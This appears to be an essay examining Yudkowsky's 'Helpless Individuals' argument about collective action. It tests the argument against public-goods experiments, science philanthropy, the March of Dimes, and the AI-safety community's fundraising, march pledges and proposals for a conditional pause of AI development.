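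Holding α constant as the group grows also raises the total value of each contribution, because more people benefit from it. This suits research, since one person's use of a discovery leaves no less for others. Olson's argument is strongest when a fixed benefit is divided among more people. Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) tested that case in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*. They gave 100 players an α of 0.1 and 1,000 players an α of 0.01, so that each point contributed was worth ten to the group in both cases. Spanish volunteers made one decision a day online for two weeks. In both groups, contributions started near half of the players' points, rose slightly for about three days and then declined. The researchers found no detectable difference between the two groups' average contributions.

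This is the largest such group they knew of, but they tested each group size only once. Nearly a fifth of participants across their experiments dropped out, some because a blackout cut off the server during a holiday weekend.

Pereda and colleagues also showed some groups of 100 how many people had given each amount, whereas players in the standard game see only the average. In the standard game, 9% of players always gave at least 80% of their points, compared with between 10% and 21% in the groups that saw the full breakdown. The effect is uncertain, because two repetitions of one version had quite different results, but it bears on Yudkowsky's advice that donors should let others know they have given.

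*Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, also from 2019, reports that half a century of research has produced no consensus on how group size affects cooperation. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, found that middle-sized groups cooperated most when the benefits of further contributions diminished. None of this work points to a sharp drop in cooperation near a group size of 50.

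These experiments don't show that 1,000 strangers would fund a laboratory, because the experimenters supplied the money, guaranteed the return and paid it out soon afterwards. In the earlier example of the $100,000 project, a $10 gift returns 0.15 cents to the giver, an α of 0.00015, which is less than a hundredth of the lowest value Weimann and colleagues tried. The players also joined an existing group, whereas the essay is about groups that nobody manages to start.

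### Who pays for research

Official statistics support Yudkowsky's broad picture. According to the US National Science Foundation, the federal government paid for about 40% of the country's basic research in the early 2020s, companies paid for more than a third, and universities and other nonprofits paid for most of the rest. The statistics don't list individual donors separately, but some of their money is included in the nonprofit and university totals.

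One reader of the essay objected that Americans do give a lot to universities, and sensibly leave the choice of projects to people who know more. In *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (2012), the economist Fiona Murray estimated that philanthropists gave over $4 billion a year to university research, including buildings and endowments, and supplied almost 30% of the annual research funds at leading universities. For *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (2024), Louis Shekhtman, Alexander Gates and Albert-László Barabási used tax filings to trace nearly a million grants to universities and research institutions. They describe the total as comparable to federal research funding, though a grant to a university can pay for much besides research. They also found that funders favoured nearby institutions and tended to keep supporting the same ones.

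These sums are larger than a reader of the essay would expect. But they come mainly from foundations and rich people, both of which Yudkowsky mentions. Donors' preference for their local university also fits his view that they aren't simply funding the best science. His claim still holds if it is about the general public.

Individuals do sometimes support science on a small scale. One reader described friends who raised money from individuals every year for grants to young biologists. Each grant was about the size of one paycheck, and the number of grants had grown from one to four. Another reader pointed to the Great Backyard Bird Count, in which more than 150,000 people a year report the birds they see. These people give time rather than money, and theirs is one of the few kinds of science that amateurs can help with in their spare time.

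Crowdfunding is a better test, because researchers ask strangers to pay for a particular project. Henry Sauermann, Chiara Franzoni and Kourosh Shafi studied more than 700 campaigns on the website Experiment.com in *Crowdfunding scientific research* (2019). The site collects the money only if a campaign reaches its target, so backers' pledges are conditional. The projects were small by the standards of research grants, and many came from students. Students and junior researchers succeeded more often than senior scientists, and a scientist's previous publications made little difference. So the public will fund particular science, at least in small amounts, and it chooses differently from a grant committee. The study doesn't show whether the public chooses worse, because it measured success at raising money rather than the value of the research.

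### The March of Dimes

The polio vaccine is the hardest case for the essay. President Franklin Roosevelt, whose leg paralysis was attributed to polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. The entertainer Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to send dimes to the White House, and about 2.7 million arrived. The foundation kept raising money from the public every year. It paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and for the 1954 field trial, which involved about 1.8 million schoolchildren. In April 1955 the trial's organisers announced that the vaccine worked.

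This was mass giving, over 17 years, to slow, specialised research that was not certain to succeed. Yudkowsky makes an exception for "a disease with gruesome victims", and polio fits it. The campaign's posters showed children in leg braces. But the number of victims doesn't explain the donations, because accidents and cancer each killed more American children in those years. The foundation had to create much of the feeling that led people to give.

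The foundation also avoided most of the obstacles in Yudkowsky's list by offering people something like the experience of a band, even though it was a national institution. Volunteers couldn't develop a vaccine, but huge numbers of them knocked on doors in the Mothers' March. Donors had to wait years for the vaccine, but meanwhile they could see their money helping patients, and the foundation spent more on care than on research. It worked through some 3,000 local chapters, so the person asking for a dime was often a neighbour.

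Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that the charity began because a president founded it, and that "occasional individuals of great power" are on his list, but this doesn't explain why millions of people kept giving after Roosevelt died in 1945. If every success can be attributed to a gruesome disease or a powerful man, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the essay's argument. It is more useful to read the case as showing that organisers can partly create emotional fit. How often they can do so is unclear, since few research charities have come close to repeating this one's success.

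### The polywell and the diet

The US Navy was already funding Bussard's fusion device when Yudkowsky asked why philanthropists weren't paying to test it. The Navy had supported the work for years before a break in the mid-2000s, resumed in 2007, and in September 2009 gave Bussard's company a contract worth nearly $8 million. In 2015 the company published results showing improved confinement of high-energy electrons, which is a step towards a reactor but still a long way from one. It then looked for private investors to pay for the next stage.

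So the polywell was less neglected than the essay implies, although the money came from the military, as Yudkowsky's theory would predict. Individuals would have struggled to replace that money. Bussard had estimated that a full-scale machine would cost around $200 million, or $100 each from two million people. Investors, who unlike donors can hope to profit from selling power, have since put billions of dollars into other fusion companies.

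Roberts hypothesised that the body learns to associate flavours with calories, and that this raises the weight it tries to maintain. He recommended taking some calories without flavour, such as sugar water or very light olive oil, between meals. The diet would have been far cheaper to test than a fusion reactor, and many of his readers tried it on themselves and compared notes online. Self-experiment costs almost nothing and gives a quick personal result, but it can't separate the effect of the oil from that of paying attention to one's weight. That takes a controlled trial. Roberts died in 2014, and no large trial of the diet seems to have followed.

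## The AI-safety community as a test case

Some people who read *Helpless Individuals* in 2009 later helped build a movement to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Preventing one would be a global public good, and most of the work, like research on cattle genetics, lacks the emotional appeal of rescuing a puppy.

We can't conclude from the AI-safety community's history that the essay caused any of it. Yudkowsky was raising money and looking for allies before he wrote it, and no founder or funder seems to have credited it since. One community is also a small sample, and this one is unusual. But we can still compare its history with what we would expect if the essay were right.

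### Who paid

In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, an entrepreneur, offered to match other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000. Donors gave the full amount. Matching doubles what a gift achieves, but the donor's personal benefit is still tiny, so by Olson's reasoning it should hardly affect a selfish donor. But matching may well make giving feel better, which is the part of the problem that interested Yudkowsky.

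The institute, now MIRI, was still using the same device 15 years later. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes an appeal in December 2025, its first in six years. About 350 individuals gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, added $1.6 million. More than 70% of the individuals' money arrived on or after 25 December, as donors hurried to secure the whole match. This was MIRI's most successful fundraiser, but it fell well short of its $6 million goal. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The 350 individuals supplied about 11% of the total, giving more than $5,000 each on average.

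The longer record looks similar. MIRI's *Top Contributors* counts 4,872 contributors over its history and lists those who gave at least $5,000 and wanted recognition. The five largest gave about 70% of the listed money. The list leaves out everyone who gave less than $5,000, so this figure overstates their share of all donations, but the list also leaves out Moskovitz's $10 million. By comparison, Roosevelt's polio appeal brought in 2.7 million dimes.

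Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, depends on even fewer people. In August 2026 its donation page showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, an average of about $21,000 each. Lightcone had warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for the year. Its donors therefore faced a version of the threshold problem, because a gift would achieve much less if the others didn't give enough.

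For the field as a whole, the best summary is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a website where people can fund projects in public. Its estimates for some of the main funders are:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mainly Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $409M | $1B |
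| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Manifund | Donors on an open platform | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Individual donations and a seed grant | $1.2M | $4M |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 funding counted in the bulletin. The figures are rough, because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, the two funders that ordinary donors can most easily use, account for a little over 1%. The total excludes gifts made directly to organisations such as MIRI. The Transformative AI Fund's predecessor gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, so this source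 of funding shrank while the field was growing.

A few rich people have provided most of the field's funding, as the essay would predict, but this only weakly supports Yudkowsky's explanation. Wealth is so unequal that a few people can easily outspend thousands, and Olson also expected the members with the largest stake in a public good to pay for most of it while the rest benefited without paying. The scale of the giving is more surprising. Yudkowsky thought that private foundations favour science that sounds charitable. Research on the inner workings of software doesn't obviously sound charitable, yet it now attracts hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

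Rich donors have their own free-rider problem, because two people who both want a project to exist can each wait for the other to pay. Lightcone launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to address this. The platform lets funders compare what they want to support and split the cost, under the slogan "The commons without the tragedy". According to Manifund, Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million for the first round if others put in $10 million. By November the platform was expected to distribute about $45 million, so the conditional pledge seems to have worked. Coordination was easy in this case, because the site names only six funders and everyone would notice if one of them held back.

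Yudkowsky is now one of the 15 evaluators advising those funders, a group very similar to the grant committees he described in 2009.

### What members built

In the summer of 2009 the Singularity Institute brought 15 LessWrong readers to a large house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects about catastrophic risk. That December it invited more people as visiting fellows. Much like the groups *Church vs. Taskforce* had recommended in March, these were small, met face to face, and had a job to do. If Yudkowsky was right about bands, his readers should have been good at working in such groups.

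*The Craft & The Community* (Bendini, 2017), a long post-mortem of Yudkowsky's series by a member of the community, complains that volunteer projects usually turn into one person's heroic effort. The leader gets nearly all the credit, so other people see little reward in helping, and the leader ends up doing nearly all the work. Projects without revenue can't pay anyone to do the dull parts. Volunteers wait for direct instructions, don't say how much time they can offer, and move on to something newer years before the project could succeed.

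Olson's theory fits the first complaint, because credit is a selective incentive and the leader gets all of it. The loss of interest looks like another case of poor emotional fit, except that people are giving time instead of money. But all of these failures can happen in a small group. Instincts that only suit groups of up to 50 people wouldn't explain why 15 volunteers can't share out the dull work.

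Bendini also asks why the community hasn't "managed to beat the control group", meaning that the typical member seems about as successful as they would have been without it. This is an impression, since nobody has tracked a comparable group of people who never found LessWrong. Bendini cites Patri Friedman, who left the forum and got further with his plan for floating cities, including an agreement with French Polynesia that lapsed soon afterwards. Bendini suggests that Yudkowsky's writing attracted people who would rather read and debate than act, in which case the community's record is better evidence about them than about people in general.

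Sarah Constantin argued the same year in *The Craft Is Not the Community* that projects meant to change the outside world belong outside the community. The Center for Applied Rationality has run workshops since 2012, but its co-founder Anna Salamon later acknowledged that it hadn't got very far towards an effective art of rationality.

Other organisations did last, including MIRI, which is more than two decades old. Lightcone Infrastructure says its team revived LessWrong, built a companion forum for technical research on AI alignment, and helped create a grant-making process that distributed over $80 million in five years. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, according to Manifund. These organisations pay their staff, in line with Yudkowsky's post *Money*, and rely more on large donors than on volunteers. They are evidence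 that useful institutions can get started, though none of them needed large numbers of supporters.

### A march that needs 100,000 people

The community's most direct attempt to raise a crowd began with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book's website has a page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where people can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge, because the organisers say a small march can send the wrong message. They promise to try to give at least a month's notice.

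Raemon, the LessWrong member who designed the pledge page, publicised it in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* when 711 people had pledged. He hoped to pass 1,000, the fewest pledges he thought would make visitors believe the march might really happen. At the end of May 2026, at least three months later, the page showed 1,056 pledges, and another 1,896 people had asked for updates. That is the latest count available, though MIRI was still asking for pledges in August. At that pace, it would take more than 70 years to get enough pledges for the march to go ahead.

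A straight-line forecast is unreliable here, because pledges might snowball if the total began to look plausible. The organisers also hadn't pushed hard. Raemon's argument for the page was that "conditional kickstarters are cheap", and MIRI could decide later whether to make the march a priority. So the count shows that removing the danger of going first isn't enough to bring in 100,000 people, but not that they are unwilling to march.

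The theory of conditional pledges suggests why. When a project has 1% of the support it needs, another signature is very unlikely to decide whether it succeeds, so even half a minute of typing may seem pointless. A treaty would also protect people who stayed at home. And unlike money held by Kickstarter, a promise to travel can't be collected. One reader said that even with 30 days' notice, they would be free on fewer than half of the possible dates. Raemon replied that he expected most people outside the community to treat the pledge as a promise to try in good faith.

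Another reader wanted to start with a march of 10,000 people, perhaps in San Francisco, where many supporters already live. The reader argued that a march of that size would get into the news and make the next one easier, and pointed to Moscow in 2011, where a first rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people after a disputed election led to a second about twice as large. Raemon at first said that 10,000 marchers would do approximately nothing, but later withdrew that. He argued instead that no city had more than a few thousand likely marchers, so either target would mean recruiting the general public and asking famous people for big favours, which he would rather do only once. He also worried that a long series of protests would tire people out and become hostile to technology in general.

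Raemon's better point is that the threshold changes what people are willing to do. One supporter would drop everything and fly to Washington for a march of 100,000, but not for one of 10,000. Small marches can be discouraging. The page for PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty* lists seven people as having gone. The Moscow reader still has a reply to the fear of wasted effort, which is that a modest march can recruit people for the next one, unlike a huge march that never happens. But Raemon noted that the Moscow rallies were enormous from the start, so they don't show that starting small works.

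Some people who wanted to stop superintelligence were put off by the wording. The page states that "we believe" everyone will die if anyone builds it with current methods, but one reader who was inclined to march put the probability below 50%. This resembles the behaviour Yudkowsky criticised in *Your Price for Joining*, where supporters refuse to join because of a flaw they could tolerate. But it's also a reason for organisers to ask for less agreement, and Raemon himself thought a march that size would need to welcome a wider range of views.

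### Asking everyone to stop at once

A conditional pledge might work better among the few thousand people who build the most advanced AI. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026, proposes one. Researchers would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for some number of months if enough colleagues at every leading lab did the same. Organisers would keep the names secret until the condition was met and publish only each lab's total, without naming the lab.

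The proposal leaves open the number of signers and the number of months. It starts with seven labs, including two in China, and requires enough signers at every one, which is a hard condition to meet. If each lab independently had an 80% chance of reaching its number, the chance that all seven would is only about 21%. Researchers could lose their jobs, and some foreign staff in the United States would then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. The proposer knew of no risk-free way to check that a signer works at a lab without alerting the employer. One reader objected that even a successful walkout might slow progress less than its supporters hope, if progress depends more on computing power than on researchers.

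The proposal also had no organiser. The person who wrote it couldn't take it on and offered it to anyone who would. Critics of *Helpless Individuals* had asked for an example of an institution that fails to exist, and this is a fair candidate because it has a design, a purpose and a known list of obstacles. It is less clear whether it should exist. The first obstacle was finding somebody to do the work, well before the fear of signing alone became a problem.

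On 11 July 2026 protesters in San Francisco asked the heads of the companies to make a similar promise. They wanted each major lab to commit publicly to pausing the development of more powerful models if every other major lab credibly does the same. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi, the organiser, expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Sloan (2026), who joined because the demand was so clear, estimated in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that the crowd was in the low hundreds.

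These protesters set no threshold for themselves. They turned up without knowing how many others would, and asked the companies to act conditionally. A lab that made the promise would risk little, since it would have to pause only if its rivals did. The difficulty is the word "credibly", because without a way to check that others have really stopped, a lab could promise to pause and secretly carry on, free riding for a large prize. Sloan quotes a statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, that it expects Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Institute says this depends on systems for verifying a pause, which it will help to build.

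On 28 July, employees of the labs took that problem to the government by publishing *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter explains that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 a few days later.

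The letter gathered more names in a day than the Washington march had in months, but signing it was much easier. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) pointed out that it didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that his company had helped with the wording. Employees rarely risk much by agreeing with their bosses. Even so, akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously.

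"Helpless Individuals" predicts this turn to the state fairly well. More than a thousand people with a common interest, many of them well paid and in touch with each other, asked the state, one of the few large institutions Yudkowsky thought could exist, to solve their problem. Economists would also expect this, but would be less gloomy about it. The signers understood the incentives and wanted someone who could change them for every company at once.

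Some people in the community think a company that believes AI is this dangerous should stop even if the others won't. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, disagrees. If a global pause is impossible, he wants the more careful companies to be ahead, so that they can spend their lead on safety research before releasing anything more powerful. In an ordinary collective action problem, someone who contributes alone at least helps everyone else a little. If Alexander is right, this problem is worse, because a careful company that stops alone may leave everyone in more danger.

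By the autumn, the protests were drawing on a much wider set of groups. Irreplaceable called on people to walk out on 20 October in its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which had no threshold and listed 18 partners. These included the July march's organisers, a nurses' union, the Women's March and the environmental group Sunrise Movement. Most of the partners had formed around other causes, so they could bring members who didn't have to be recruited through worries about superintelligence. Yudkowsky said that science survives by attaching itself to organisations that exist for other reasons, and a protest movement can do the same. But the partners may want different things. A few days before the July march, Trazzi quoted Alexander telling supporters to expect about half the participants to come from groups such as those opposing data centres.

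MIRI has meanwhile tried to reach the public directly, launching an advertising campaign in November 2026 about the threat to everything people love, with plans for cinemas and outdoor posters in New York. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong member approves of appealing to emotion but complains that the advertisement never explains why superintelligence would kill anyone. Another member thought it was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies. The March of Dimes had less to explain because its donors already knew what polio did to children.
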